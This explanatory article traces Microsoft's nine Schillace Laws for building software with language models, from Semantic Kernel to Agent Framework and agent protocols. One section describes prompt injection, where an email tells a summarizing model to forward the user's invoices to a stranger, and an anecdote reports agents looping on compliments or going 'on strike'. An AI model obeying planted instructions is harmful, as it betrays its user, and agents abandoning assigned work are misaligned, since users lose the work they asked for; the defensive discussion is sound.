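# The Schillace Laws of Semantic AI: Nine Rules for Building Software with Language Models

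## How the nine laws were written, published and received

The Schillace Laws of Semantic AI are nine short rules for building software that uses a large language model as a component. Microsoft published them in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. They are named after Sam Schillace, a deputy chief technology officer at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4 and spent the autumn and winter before its release trying to build things with it. Together they contain fewer than a hundred words. They are practical advice drawn from one engineer's experience, and Schillace is uneasy about the word "laws".

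Schillace made his name with Writely, a word-processing start-up that he co-founded and ran. Google bought it in 2006 and turned it into Google Docs. He later ran almost all of Google Apps, including Gmail, according to ITPro's *Box adds former Googler to executive team*. He joined Microsoft in 2021. His current title is a little uncertain. Todd Bishop introduced him in November 2024 as "a deputy CTO" in *AI, Google Docs, and the messiness of innovation*, which suggests that Microsoft has more than one. Susanna Ray wrote in *How 6 people behind well-known technologies are shaping AI at Microsoft*, a company profile from October 2025, that he heads a prototyping team in the office of the chief technology officer, but she did not give his title.

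### Models, prompts, code and orchestrators

A large language model, or model, is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in reply to an input, called the prompt. The prompt can be a question, an instruction, a document with a request attached, or all of these. Code is the older kind of program, a list of instructions in a language such as Python or C# that a computer carries out exactly as written.

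Ordinary code and language models behave very differently, and most of the nine rules follow from that difference. Code normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same data, while a model given the same prompt twice can produce different wording and sometimes a different answer. However, a model can handle a loosely phrased request that no programmer foresaw, whereas code handles only the cases that somebody wrote it to handle.

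A program that combines prompts and code needs an orchestrator, which is software that runs them in order and passes the results from one to the next. For example, an application might read a long chat between colleagues and put the most important next step on the user's to-do list. Code fetches the chat. The model summarizes it in response to one prompt and picks out the next step in response to a second. Code then adds that step to the list.

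That example comes from Microsoft's *Hello, Semantic Kernel!* (2023), which introduced the orchestrator that Schillace's team had begun. Semantic Kernel is an open-source toolkit whose building blocks at launch were "skills", each either a prompt or a piece of ordinary code. "Memories" supplied context, and "connectors" reached live data and outside services. A "planner" turned the user's request into a series of steps and picked the skills, memories and connectors for each step.

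### From early access to a list of rules

Schillace told the story of the laws in *Presenting the AI Engineer World's Fair* (2024), an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for people who build products with AI models. The episode came out on 29 March 2024, a year after the laws were published and a year and a half after the events he described, so his account is a recollection.

Schillace got access to GPT-4 in September 2022. He plays music, and in one of his first, playful experiments he asked for a fiddle tune in ABC notation, which writes music with ordinary keyboard characters. GPT-4 composed one, and he then tested whether it could change the key. The results astonished him. He compared the feeling to what he felt at the start of cloud computing, when Writely was new, and he thought he was seeing the second version of the whole computer industry.

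The idea he formed then runs through all nine rules. He argued that computing had until then been about syntax, meaning exact form. People had to translate their descriptions of the world into forms a machine could accept, using programming languages and schemas (definitions of which fields a piece of data must have). GPT-4 made it possible to work with semantics, or meaning. A person could now express an intention, with its nuance and fuzziness, and the model would do a good part of the translating. Law 3 states this contrast almost word for word, and the contrast presumably also explains the "semantic" in both Semantic Kernel and Semantic AI.

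Schillace turned to developer tools almost immediately. He and a small team built Semantic Kernel, which he called "one of the very early orchestrators", because he wanted to combine code and model calls in the same program. People inside the company were excited. By his account, Bill Gates had been sceptical about the technology but changed his mind after watching GPT-4 beat a champion student at an advanced biology exam. About three weeks later, Schillace went to show Gates what his team was building. He began by saying that Gates would have dismissed it three weeks before, and that he himself would probably have agreed. Law 1's optimism that models will keep improving dates from this period.

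The team kept building through the autumn and winter, and Schillace drew the rules from that work. He likened them to *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley's collection of essays on programming, and said that he generally turns lessons into aphorisms, such as "Pixels are free", to help himself remember them. At least one rule, law 8, grew out of his failed attempts to make GPT-4 return an answer with no reasoning around it.

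Schillace also made clear that he builds applications with models that others have trained, and does not build or research models himself. The rules therefore cover how to get good work out of a finished model, not how to train one.

Microsoft's *Schillace Laws of Semantic AI*, a page in its developer documentation, traces the rules to work with "a variety of" language models. Schillace's own account is nearly all about GPT-4, and so is the company's blog post. His account is probably more accurate, in which case the rules are based on a few months of trial and error by a small team, mostly with one model. The documentation supports each rule with reasons and a few short examples, but no measurements.

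### Publication and the list itself

Schillace did not set out to publish laws. He said in the interview that a designer who works with him had decided to put Schillace's name on them and send them out. The designer was John Maeda, then Microsoft's vice-president of design and artificial intelligence. Maeda had already written *The Laws of Simplicity*, which may be where the word "laws" came from.

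Microsoft launched Semantic Kernel on 17 March 2023, along with a free course on the training site LinkedIn Learning. Six days later Maeda presented the laws on the company's developer blog, in *Early Lessons From GPT-4* (2023). They had probably appeared earlier, because Maeda mentioned in the post that the course included an overview of them and that the documentation already contained them.

The nine rules, in Microsoft's order and wording, each with a short explanation:

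1. "Don't write code if the model can do it." The second half of the rule, "the model will get better, but the code won't", gives the reason.
2. "Trade leverage for precision; use interaction to mitigate." Leverage is how much useful work a system does for each unit of instruction. Precision is how exactly and repeatably it does what someone intended.
3. "Code is for syntax and process; models are for semantics and intent." Exact procedures go to code, and questions of meaning go to the model.
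4. "The system will be as brittle as its most brittle part." Brittle software breaks as soon as something differs slightly from what its programmer expected.
5. "Ask Smart to Get Smart." A simple question gets a generic answer, and a detailed, well-informed one gets something better.
6. "Uncertainty is an exception throw." Code that meets a problem it cannot handle "throws an exception": it stops and hands the problem up to the part of the program that called it. Schillace wanted a model's doubts to travel upwards in the same way.
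7. "Text is the universal wire protocol." A wire protocol is an agreed format in which programs exchange data. The proposal here is to use plain text.
8. "Hard for you is hard for the model." If a task would tax a person, it is better to break it into easier steps.
9. "Beware pareidolia of consciousness; the model can be used against itself." Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds or electric sockets. Schillace's warning is against seeing a human mind in a model, and his suggestion is to have the model check work that it produced itself.

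Maeda sorted the laws into "roughly three buckets": the relationship between code and models (laws 1, 3 and 7), trade-offs and challenges (laws 2, 4, 6 and 8), and limitations and opportunities (laws 5 and 9). The groups overlap, since law 8 is about what is hard for a model and would fit equally well among the limitations.

He also gave one worked example, in which he had asked Schillace how to make GPT-4 produce valid JSON, a text format for data that other programs can read only if every bracket and comma is in place. Schillace offered three tricks. The first was to set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero. The second was to end the prompt with the opening characters of the desired JSON, so that the model would continue from there. The third was to check the result with an ordinary JSON parser, which reads the format and reports errors. If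 it found one, the program would send the error message and the faulty text back to the model, and repeat this until the JSON passed.

Maeda presented the tricks as examples of laws 1, 2 and 6. Some fit the laws only loosely, since lowering the temperature has little to do with whether to write code. But the third trick is a good small example of the kind of program Schillace had in mind, in which the model writes, code checks the output, and the two steps repeat.

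### A small response

The laws drew little response. The blog post about them shows four reader reactions and one comment, compared with 33 reactions and six comments on the post that launched Semantic Kernel six days earlier. Microsoft also included the laws in its documentation, with a paragraph explaining each, and the page was still online in September 2025. The documentation and the LinkedIn Learning course made the laws part of the official introduction to Semantic Kernel, which is evidence of Microsoft's support more than anyone else's.

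The programmer Simon Willison (2023) published the earliest notice of the laws outside Microsoft, *Schillace Laws of Semantic AI*, on his widely read blog on 30 March. The entry is a link and one sentence, which describes the laws as principles for prompt engineering (the craft of wording prompts well) and gives no opinion of them.

The warmest praise came a year later from Latent Space, whose hosts credited Schillace with "some of the first Laws of AI Engineering", but in the same episode they were promoting a conference whose presenting sponsor was Microsoft. One host, known as swyx, who had helped to make "AI engineer" a job title, also admitted that he had not known Schillace had laws named after him until he read up for the interview. If he had missed them for a year, they cannot have been widely known in the field. He endorsed most of them on air and questioned law 7 the most.

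A personal wiki also copies the list, but sustained discussion of the nine laws as a set, for or against, is hard to find. This lack of discussion is not evidence that the rules are right or wrong. Some of the advice may have spread without the name. By 2024, Schillace thought everyone understood law 5, because a field of prompt engineering had grown up around it.

Schillace told Latent Space that having his name on the laws gave him "the willies". He joked that they should be called his "best guesses", because he did not want anyone to take them for iron law. When he wrote them, he assumed that about half were wrong. A year later he thought they had all held up pretty well, but a few minutes after saying so he conceded that law 7 probably would not hold up.

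### What became of Semantic Kernel

In October 2025 Microsoft introduced Agent Framework to succeed Semantic Kernel, the toolkit the laws were published with. Agent Framework combines Semantic Kernel with AutoGen, a toolkit from Microsoft's research arm. Both older toolkits went into "maintenance mode", as Microsoft described it to VentureBeat, which meant the company would continue bug fixes and security patches but stop investing in new features.

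The new framework is for building agents, which are models that choose and carry out a series of actions with tools, with little human direction between steps. Microsoft (2026) described it in a February post as the successor to the two older toolkits. Version 1.0 followed on 3 April, when Microsoft (2026) urged developers to move their projects across and supplied software that reads existing Semantic Kernel code and drafts a migration plan. Microsoft did not mention Schillace or his laws in the announcement.

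Agent Framework is partly a continuation of Semantic Kernel. The same team built both, and soon after the October announcement Microsoft told developers to think of Agent Framework as "Semantic Kernel v2.0". Its workflow engine still combines a model's judgement with ordinary code in one repeatable process, which is what Schillace wanted an orchestrator to do in 2022. Microsoft also promised to support the original Semantic Kernel for at least a year after Agent Framework's general release, until at least April 2027.

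## Whether to leave work to the model or write code for it

Anyone who builds a program with a toolkit such as Semantic Kernel has to decide, for each step, whether a model or ordinary code should do the work. Laws 1 to 4 are about that decision. In 2023 Schillace mostly favored the model. Much of the later advice to builders leans toward code, and by 2024 Schillace had somewhat shifted that way himself.

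### What the four laws recommend

Law 1 is not to write code for anything the model can do. Microsoft argued that a step the model does fairly reliably today will improve when the next model arrives, with no further work from the builder, while a step written in code will stay as good as it was when written. Microsoft also warned that programmers slip back into spelling out every step by habit, and urged them to resist.

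Law 1 is about what happens while a program runs. Suppose a program forwards customers' emails to the right department. A programmer could write rules in code, such as sending any message that contains the word "refund" to billing, or have the program ask a model where each email belongs as it arrives. Law 1 favours the second approach. But a programmer could also ask a model to write the rules in code once, then run that code without a model. The finished program is still ordinary code, so the spread of AI-written software is not evidence for law 1 and may even count against it.

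Law 2, "Trade leverage for precision; use interaction to mitigate", is ambiguous. In Microsoft's documentation, it means giving up precision to get as much leverage as possible. The examples there are very general programs, such as "teach a year of a subject", that a user steers with a little plain text, and the explanation of law 6 contains the phrase "we are trading precision for leverage". Read literally, the law recommends the opposite, since trading one thing for another normally means giving up the first to get the second. Maeda took it literally on Microsoft's blog, where his JSON example gives up some leverage to gain precision.

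The documentation's version is probably what Schillace meant. It fits the second half of the law better, since a program can make up for imprecision about what the user wants by asking. It also fits his complaint to Latent Space in 2024 that nearly everything people had built in the previous year and a half had low leverage because they were "holding the hands of the model on everything".

Law 3 is more even-handed, giving process to code and meaning to the model. Microsoft's example was that advanced models could easily write a program to solve any sudoku but found it hard to solve one themselves. A basic solver is a few dozen lines long. It puts a digit in an empty cell, checks the row, column and box, moves on, and goes back to try another digit when it gets stuck. Programmers have published many solvers like this, so a model has plenty of examples to draw on. Working through a hard puzzle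 by the same method can take thousands of steps, and one mistake makes the steps after it unreliable.

Laws 1 and 3 can conflict. A model can usually add up a short column of figures, so under law 1 the model would do the sum, but under law 3 code would. Microsoft did not settle such cases, and conceded that the boundaries between syntax and semantics are "the hard parts of these programs".

Law 4 holds that a system is as brittle as its most brittle part. Microsoft applied this to prompts as well as code, but its advice was aimed at code. It recommended hard-coding nothing unnecessarily and putting as much of the reasoning as possible into prompts. A booking program that accepts dates only in the form 05/12/2026 will fail on "next Tuesday", however good the model behind it is.

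As a statement about reliability, law 4 is too optimistic. Suppose a program runs ten steps in a row, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and the result is right only if all ten succeed. The chance of that is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the program fails about 40% of the time even though its weakest step fails only 5% of the time. For the program to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

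These figures are invented, real steps are rarely independent, and a later step may catch an earlier mistake. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to doubt Microsoft's advice to keep code to a minimum. If a builder replaces five of the ten model steps with code that almost never fails on its expected inputs, the program's chance of success rises from 60% to about 77%.

### The case for code

Because code is repeatable, a programmer can test it against known answers and rely on the result until somebody changes the program or the environment it runs in. When it fails, the programmer can usually find the line responsible. Code also runs in a fraction of a second for almost nothing, while a model call is slower and costs money each time. Law 1 relies on models improving, but a new model can also change how working prompts behave.

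Microsoft now gives advice close to the opposite of law 1. Its *Agent Framework Overview*, which introduces Semantic Kernel's successor, says that developers who can write a function (a named piece of code that does one job) for a task should do that instead of using an agent. It warns that an agent may add needless uncertainty, delay and cost to a structured task with predictable inputs.

That rule is about agents, which seems to leave room for simpler uses of a model. However, in a later version of the page, Microsoft recommends an agent even where a single model call is enough, so "agent" covers nearly any use of a model. That version still includes the rule about functions.

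The two rules lead to the same choice for many tasks. A function that tells an angry complaint from a merely disappointed one is very hard to write, and few people would want a model to calculate a payroll without code. The rules conflict only over tasks that both code and a model can do. Schillace would use the model for those, and Microsoft would now use code. Models can do far more than they could in 2023, so the choice between the rules now affects more tasks.

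Other guides also recommend starting with code. Willison excerpted one that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in December 2024. Anthropic recommended agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or fix a path in advance, but warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. It also advised developers to adopt a complex framework only after simple code and direct model calls had proved insufficient. *A More Efficient Use of AI*, an essay from April 2026, predicts that the next systems will combine better-organized inputs with "good, old-fashioned deterministic programming". For now, companies are more interested in getting AI to work than in running it efficiently, and agents that call tools in a loop consume a lot of tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers usually charge.

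Developers can keep their existing code and let a model decide when to run it. Onawole (2025), in *How Microsoft Semantic Kernel Transforms Proven Workflows into Intelligent Agents*, describes Kemi, a fictional data analyst with a reliable script for sales charts. She gives the job to ChatGPT, which writes a new script with a dozen kinds of chart, many of them irrelevant, and produces something different each time. The solution is to keep her functions and attach a short description to each, so that a model can choose which to run. She can then ask in plain English for an analysis, some charts and an email to a colleague, and the model calls the right functions in order.

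Onawole wrote the story to promote Semantic Kernel, and it illustrates the approach without testing it. It still shows a sensible division of labour for a business that already has code it trusts. The model interprets the intent behind the request, and the code does all the calculation.

The best argument for leaving work to the model is that some work cannot be written down as steps. Engineers at Microsoft had this problem when they used AI to move software to a new version of Entra, the company's system for managing sign-ins. Much of the work depended on context, involved custom logic that matched no documented pattern, or required a careful decision about security. The team says the breakthrough came when they gave the AI a role instead of a list of steps. This is one team's report of its own project, but plenty of office work is also hard to write down as steps.

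### "Think with the model, plan with code"

By March 2024 Schillace had a new aphorism, "Think with the model, plan with code". He told Latent Space that it came out of failures. After Semantic Kernel, his team built an internal system called the "infinite chatbot", then tried to get several agents to work together on long tasks without supervision. The agents drifted. Some got stuck in loops of complimenting each other, while others produced what he described as frustration and went "on strike".

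Schillace blamed the combination of memory and randomness. Each call to a model starts afresh, so the program has to store notes and feed them back in to keep a long task coherent. If a note is missing, the model may make something up, and if many similar notes pile up, they clog the system. A mistake in a single answer does limited damage, but a mistake in a plan becomes part of the input for the next round. Schillace summed this up as "metacognition is susceptible to stochasticity", meaning that the higher-level work of deciding how to go about a task is vulnerable to randomness. He was still writing about the subject in July 2025, in a newsletter subtitled "The dangers of feedback loops, memory, and LLMs".

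Schillace's example of a design that worked was the "textbook factory", which he had written in 2023. It had about 200 lines of Python and six very short prompts. The user typed a sentence, such as a request for ninth-grade US history, and one prompt extracted the topic and the level. The program then made about a thousand model calls to choose a curriculum, divide it into chapters, write the lessons, and add a teacher's guide with answers and a table of contents. The Python code, which he called a "code exoskeleton", fixed the order of the work.

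Schillace told Latent Space that the program was both "super reliable" and "super brittle" because it always produced a textbook but could never produce a cookbook or a novel. The textbook could still contain errors. If each of a thousand calls had a 99.9% chance of being right, there would be a 63% chance of at least one error in the book. The fixed plan is meant to keep a bad lesson from affecting the remaining chapters. He gave no figures for how accurate the lessons were.

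The aphorism is consistent with the wording of law 1 but conflicts with much of the reasoning Microsoft gave for it. Law 1 covers only what the model can do, and Schillace had found that models could not plan well. The aphorism can also be read as an application of law 3, which assigned "process" to code from the start, since a plan for writing a textbook is a process. But Microsoft's 2023 explanation of law 1 named the model's "capacity to plan" as one of the two abilities to build on, and law 4 came with advice to keep step-by-step code to a minimum. A 200-line exoskeleton is hard to reconcile with either.

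Schillace thought the division would change. He told Latent Space that in the next stage, a model would write a plan of 10 or 20 lines, and ordinary software would carry it out by calling large, dependable blocks of existing code. Asking the model to generate 100,000 lines afresh each time would be too random to rely on. The plans would improve as models improved. Kemi's agent is a small version of the same idea, with the model choosing the steps and code performing them.

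### The evidence by late 2026

Microsoft's claim about sudoku was based on the models of early 2023, and it probably no longer holds for ordinary puzzles. Newer models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps with sudoku. A more lasting question is whether a model can carry out an exact procedure as reliably as a computer.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested this on 11 leading models. They gave each model a program in a small C-like language and formal rules defining what every instruction does. The model had to predict the program's final values without running it. Under the normal rules, the best models were correct up to 90% of the time.

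The researchers then changed the rules. One version swapped the meanings of the plus and minus signs, and another replaced the usual symbols with unfamiliar characters from the Caucasian Albanian script. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points under changed rules and with more complicated programs. Writing out every step of a run correctly was even harder. Most models never managed it, and the best got 35% right.

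An ordinary interpreter, the software that runs programs, follows either set of rules easily, and the researchers used interpreters to produce the answer key. Many businesses have local rules that contradict the usual practice, such as an unusual way of counting working days, though few redefine the plus sign. A model that falls back on the usual practice will get these rules wrong, and the errors will be easy to miss. That is a good argument for the "process" half of law 3. It does not show that models cannot handle procedures at all, because a working agent can write a program and run it. The tested models are also older than the best ones of December 2026.

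To test whether the long answers were the real obstacle, the same group set a simpler task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026). Models had to decide whether a program runs or stops with an error and, if it stops, name the rule it broke. The researchers planted five kinds of error, including division by zero and the use of an undeclared variable. The models still relied on patterns learned in training, and did especially badly when the symbols changed. The study covered only open-source models, so it is weaker evidence about the strongest systems.

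Cost is a weaker reason to write code than it was in 2023, because the price of a given level of model performance has fallen steeply since then. Agents can use up the saving by making more calls, and lower prices do not make a model's output more repeatable. Still, a builder who wrote code in 2023 mainly to save money has reason to compare the costs again.

The second half of law 1, that the code won't get better, has held up less well. It was a reasonable assumption when improving a program meant paying a programmer to rewrite it, but models can now do much of that rewriting. Anthropic's engineers, for example, rely heavily on Claude for their coding.

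Anthropic is not a typical employer, but if a model can revise code with little effort, a better model can produce better code as well as better answers. Someone still has to ask for the revision, whereas a prompt benefits as soon as the new model is connected. But the revised code can be tested before anyone uses it. Microsoft advised developers to write a function and added in the next sentence that they could use AI to help write it.

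### What Schillace's team built next

Schillace's team has since put much of this into practice in Microsoft's *Amplifier*, an experimental assistant for software development. Its central "kernel", about 2,600 lines of code, starts and stops sessions and connects the other parts. Nearly everything else can be replaced, including the model, the tools and a set of 14 specialized agents, such as one for hunting bugs and another for designing systems. Users can have Amplifier write new modules for itself. Microsoft describes it as a research demonstrator and warns that the safety systems are not yet in place.

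In an earlier version of Amplifier, Microsoft promoted what it called "metacognitive recipes", a phrase that recalls Schillace's bumper sticker. A user described a goal and the thinking process for reaching it, and Amplifier built a tool that followed the process. Without writing any code, one user got a blog-writing tool that extracted the writer's style, drafted a post, reviewed it against the sources and then against the style, and refined it with feedback. The tool still plans with code, but the model writes that code, a possibility that law 1 does not cover.

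Recipes later became files in YAML, a text format for structured settings. *Understanding Recipes* compares them to cooking recipes. The author sets out the whole workflow in advance, and software carries out each step in order and passes the results along. The *Recipes Bundle* documentation says the software can also stop for a person's approval. It saves its progress after every step, so a user can stop and resume later. According to *Multi-Step Orchestration* (2026), the package came to 10,156 lines of Python, nearly four times the size of the kernel. Brian Krabach, who works in the same Microsoft office as Schillace, made 68 of its 74 recorded changes, and Schillace made one. There were no performance benchmarks.

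*The Seventh Layer*, a first-person account of a problem with an agent pipeline, shows why the team came to prefer changing the pipeline's structure to adding instructions. A research agent was supposed to label its confidence "high", "medium" or "low", but kept returning numbers such as 0.97. The prompt grew to 393 lines, 150 of them about format, and all four test runs still failed. The fix was to delete those 150 lines and add a separate stage that converted the output by fixed rules, with 0.8 and above becoming "high". The next run succeeded. One successful run is weak evidence, but under law 3 a rule like that would belong in code. The collection of articles on Amplifier's *Architecture & Philosophy* presents the episode as a case for fixing the architecture instead of the instructions.

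Microsoft's main product has moved in a similar direction, but it still lets models plan, although Schillace concluded in 2024 that they are not good at it. In July 2026, Ibekwe (2026) announced version 1.0 of a feature that lets developers write an Agent Framework workflow in YAML and review it like any other configuration file. The same month, Microsoft declared a pattern called Magentic stable for Python and .NET. In this pattern, the developer supplies a goal, a manager and some specialist agents, and the manager decides how the team should work.

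Some code remains even around very independent agents. *The Coming Loop*, an essay from June 2026, describes an outer loop in the "harness", the ordinary software that surrounds a model. This code no longer dictates the agent's steps, but it determines whether the work is over. When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness can send another message, start a fresh session or pass the task to another machine.

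Schillace has also become less sure where the improvement comes from. Law 1 said the code wouldn't get better. *Self-Improving Amplifier* (Krabach and Schillace, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent monitors its own work, identifies the tools it lacks and builds them, with no change to the underlying model. In *Cranky Old Sam*, Schillace used three prompts to make an agent that reviews designs for needless complexity, and his engineers found it useful. He could not tell whether the improvement was in the model or in the harness, which is code, and suspected "a bit of both".

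## Whether programs should pass plain text, and what to do when the model is unsure

A program that divides its work between models and code has to pass results from one step to the next. Law 7, "Text is the universal wire protocol", covers the form of those results. Law 6, "Uncertainty is an exception throw", covers what to do when a step has no confident result. The two rules interact because a later step can easily miss uncertainty expressed in ordinary prose.

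### The case for plain text

Programs normally exchange data in a format that their programmers have agreed on in advance. A travel site might send an airline a message with a field called "departure_date", and the airline's program will look for exactly that name. If the travel site's programmers rename the field "depart_on", the airline's program will no longer find it, though a person could see that the two names mean the same thing. A fixed format also can't carry information its designers didn't plan for. If a traveller wants to leave on Saturday "but not before lunch" and there is no field for the earliest departure time, the travel site can't pass on that part of the request.

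A model can read the traveller's sentence as written. Microsoft therefore recommended natural language for passing instructions between prompts, modules and services built on models, arguing that it was less fragile than a more structured format for most uses. Microsoft also expected natural language to remain useful over time, since prompts written by unconnected people could still work together. It conceded that natural language is less precise for some uses, and allowed sparing use of structured languages such as XML, which wraps each piece of data in labels.

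The blogger apenwarr's history of the web in *Systems design 3* (2025) partly supports this view. Browsers succeeded by making sense of badly written pages. A strict version of HTML, the language of web pages, made browsers reject any page that contained a mistake, and hardly anyone adopted it. XML schemas did little better, partly because almost no software checked its own XML before sending it. JSON, which is simpler and usually comes without a schema, took over.

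apenwarr's explanation is Postel's Law, an old internet maxim that a program should be strict in what it sends and tolerant in what it accepts. Models take that tolerance to an extreme, since they can turn almost any input into orderly data. By apenwarr's reckoning, syntax was only 10% of the difficulty of connecting two systems. The other 90% was meaning, such as working out which column in one database matches which column in another, and models can now do that part. This is very close to Schillace's contrast between syntax and semantics. But apenwarr also calls models "the flakiest thing the computer industry has ever produced", and suggests asking a model to write a translation program in ordinary code instead of translating the data itself.

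Verma, Bertino and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They argue that the growing number of strict interfaces makes standards fragile and creates work for anyone connecting agents. They propose a single flexible interface, with generative AI interpreting the messages. The draft is at an early stage, and anyone may submit one.

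### The case for schemas

Code can check structured data before anyone relies on it. If the total on an invoice must be a number, a line of code can reject "about four hundred dollars". Free text gives code much less to check, so each step depends on a model correctly reading the previous step's output. Some data also has to arrive unchanged. A model that rephrases a message while passing it on may change a digit in an account number, and the new number will look just as plausible.

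Squishy Computer's *Agents want flexible schemas* places the difficulty where code and language models exchange data. Code works best with fixed fields and models work well with text, while formats such as JSON and Markdown (text with light marks for headings and lists) lie in between. One message can often include both fixed fields and text. The travel site could put Saturday's date in a date field and "not before lunch" in a notes field.

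Text is also a poor way to pass on images and sound. A description of an X-ray leaves out most of what a radiologist would look for, and a transcript of a phone call loses the tone of voice.

The most serious objection is about security. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. If a program asks a model to summarize an email, and the email says to forward the user's invoices to a stranger, the model may follow that instruction as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Passing text from prompt to prompt can spread the problem, because a planted instruction that remains in the first summary reaches the next model looking like the program's own output. Komoroske (2025), in *Bits and Bobs 9/8/25*, quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that solving prompt injection will take "some new fundamental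 science of LLMs".

Schemas do not solve it either, because the model still reads the email's words when a program puts them in a JSON field labelled "body". But a schema can limit the damage. If the step that reads strangers' emails can return only the name of one of five departments, a planted sentence can at worst send the email to the wrong department.

### Schillace's second thoughts

In his 2024 interview with Latent Space, Schillace said he was not sure he would defend law 7 entirely. The host swyx had asked about multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and Schillace said he had none to work with when he wrote the law.

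He pointed out that the law says "text", not "English", and gave the example of TypeChat, a tool that gets models to return precise, correctly formed code. This reading defends the law's wording but removes most of its content, because JSON and XML are also text and a rule that recommends only text rules out very little. Microsoft's 2023 explanation had plainly favoured natural language over structured formats.

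When image generators such as DALL-E appeared, Schillace thought Photoshop was in trouble because people would describe the pictures they wanted. He said he was wrong, because users still needed editing tools. He wanted to be able to tell a program to find the dog in a picture, mask around it and make it larger. That program would have to take an image as well as text.

He expected AI systems to end up looking like Unix, the operating system whose small programs pass data to one another through "pipes". Some pipes would carry text and others binary data, which only software can read. This mixture would also suit the many systems companies already have.

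On 15 August, Schillace (2025) returned to the subject in a *Sunday Letters* piece called "Schemas are a hack", subtitled "well, at least an optimization". The subtitle softens the title's apparent return to law 7, since an optimization that saves time or resources can be worth keeping for decades. Someone could see schemas that way and still expect binary pipes for pictures, so the title is not enough to show that he had gone back to his original position.

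### How agent protocols combine structure and text

Two current agent protocols put free text inside a strict format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes how an agent uses a tool or data source. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. Microsoft was one of the founding organizations when A2A moved to the Linux Foundation that June.

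The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification uses a weather report as an example. The agent's software sends a JSON message with a request number, the name of a tool ("get_weather") and a location ("New York"). The reply is also JSON and contains the same number, a field showing whether an error occurred, and a short text that gives the temperature as 72°F and the sky as partly cloudy. Ordinary code can match the reply to the request and detect a failure, and the model can read the report without anyone having designed a schema for weather.

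MCP has since gained more structure. Its June 2025 revision added structured output, so a tool can return fields for code to read (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 revision allows that output to be any JSON value (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The MCP software library also has a separate content type for audio.

A2A is close to the mixture Schillace predicted. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that each part of a message can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The guide's sample request is "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". The agent sending it has no access to the other agent's tools, memory or model, only a published "card" describing what the other agent can do. Plain English works well between such agents because their developers don't have to agree beforehand on a field for toll roads.

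A2A's recent history also supports Microsoft's point about fragility. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong "at the field level". The file containing an agent's card has a new name, and the single address inside it has become a list. A program written for version 0.3 gets an error if it contacts an agent that supports only version 1.0. The request about toll roads would mean the same under either version. But a model may misread a sentence without any sign of it, whereas the version error has a name and a known fix.

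### Passing doubt upwards

In ordinary programming, one function often calls a second, which calls a third. Suppose the third tries to open a missing file. It stops and throws an exception to the second. If the second has code to handle that problem, such as by opening a backup copy, that code runs. Otherwise the exception passes to the first function, which might prompt the user for the file's location. If no function handles the exception, the program stops.

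Microsoft applied the same idea to prompts that call other prompts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Portland for a conference. An outer prompt divides up the job, and an inner prompt has to choose the airport. The inner prompt has only the word "Portland", which could mean the city in Oregon or the one in Maine. Under law 6, it should report the ambiguity to the outer prompt instead of guessing. The outer prompt may have the user's calendar, which could show which city is meant. If the ambiguity remains, the program asks the user. Microsoft connected this with law 2, since a program that accepts loosely worded requests has to check what people meant.

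However, a missing file triggers an exception automatically, while a model's reply has to show that the model is unsure and another part of the program has to detect it. Microsoft's example of an unsure reply begins with "One possible way". If the next prompt summarizes that reply, "one possible way is to fly to Oregon" can easily become "fly to Oregon". Passing plain text, as law 7 recommends, makes it more likely that the uncertainty will be lost. It is safer to record it in a separate field that code can read.

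Both protocols now have such a field. An A2A task can enter an "INPUT_REQUIRED" state, which is separate from failure. The task keeps its ID, so the work can continue once the answer arrives, whereas an exception in ordinary code usually abandons the interrupted step. An MCP tool can likewise reply that it needs more information to finish.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets a tool's server ask the user a question, a procedure its documentation calls "elicitation". The server sends the question to the client, the program the user has open, which shows it to the user. The server can attach a schema so that software can check the answer. For sensitive matters, it can send the user to a web page instead, so that the answer never passes through the client. Apart from the schema, this is fairly close to what Schillace proposed.

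### Getting valid JSON

Schillace's three tricks for getting valid JSON, described in Maeda's post on Microsoft's blog, show how much a program can do about formatting errors. A temperature of zero makes the model always choose the most probable next piece of text, so its replies become more repeatable but not necessarily more correct. If the most probable reply is missing a bracket, the model will probably omit the bracket on every run.

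Models of that period often began with a friendly sentence before the JSON, which was enough to make a parser reject the reply. Starting the JSON in the prompt helped prevent this. If the prompt already ends with an opening brace and the name of the first field, the model will most likely continue with that field's value. The program then has to add the opening to the start of the reply before parsing it.

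When the parser rejects a reply, the next prompt needs to include the error message, because repeating the same prompt at temperature zero would mostly produce the same mistake. Maeda didn't mention a limit on the number of tries, but a real program needs one, and under law 6 it should report the failure upwards when it reaches the limit.

The loop looks very effective in theory. If 90% of replies are valid and each try is independent, the chance that three tries all fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The loop averages only 1.11 calls per request, since one request in ten needs a second call.

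Tries at the same request are not independent, because whatever caused the first error is still there for the second. The request may contain quotation marks that the model fails to mark correctly, or it may be so long that the reply runs out of space. Suppose 8 in every 100 requests have a feature that makes the model fail every time. The first try could still succeed 90% of the time overall, but all three tries would fail for at least 8% of requests, which is 80 times the 0.1% expected if the tries were independent. Returning the error message to the model should help with some of these requests, but a builder would have to measure how many.

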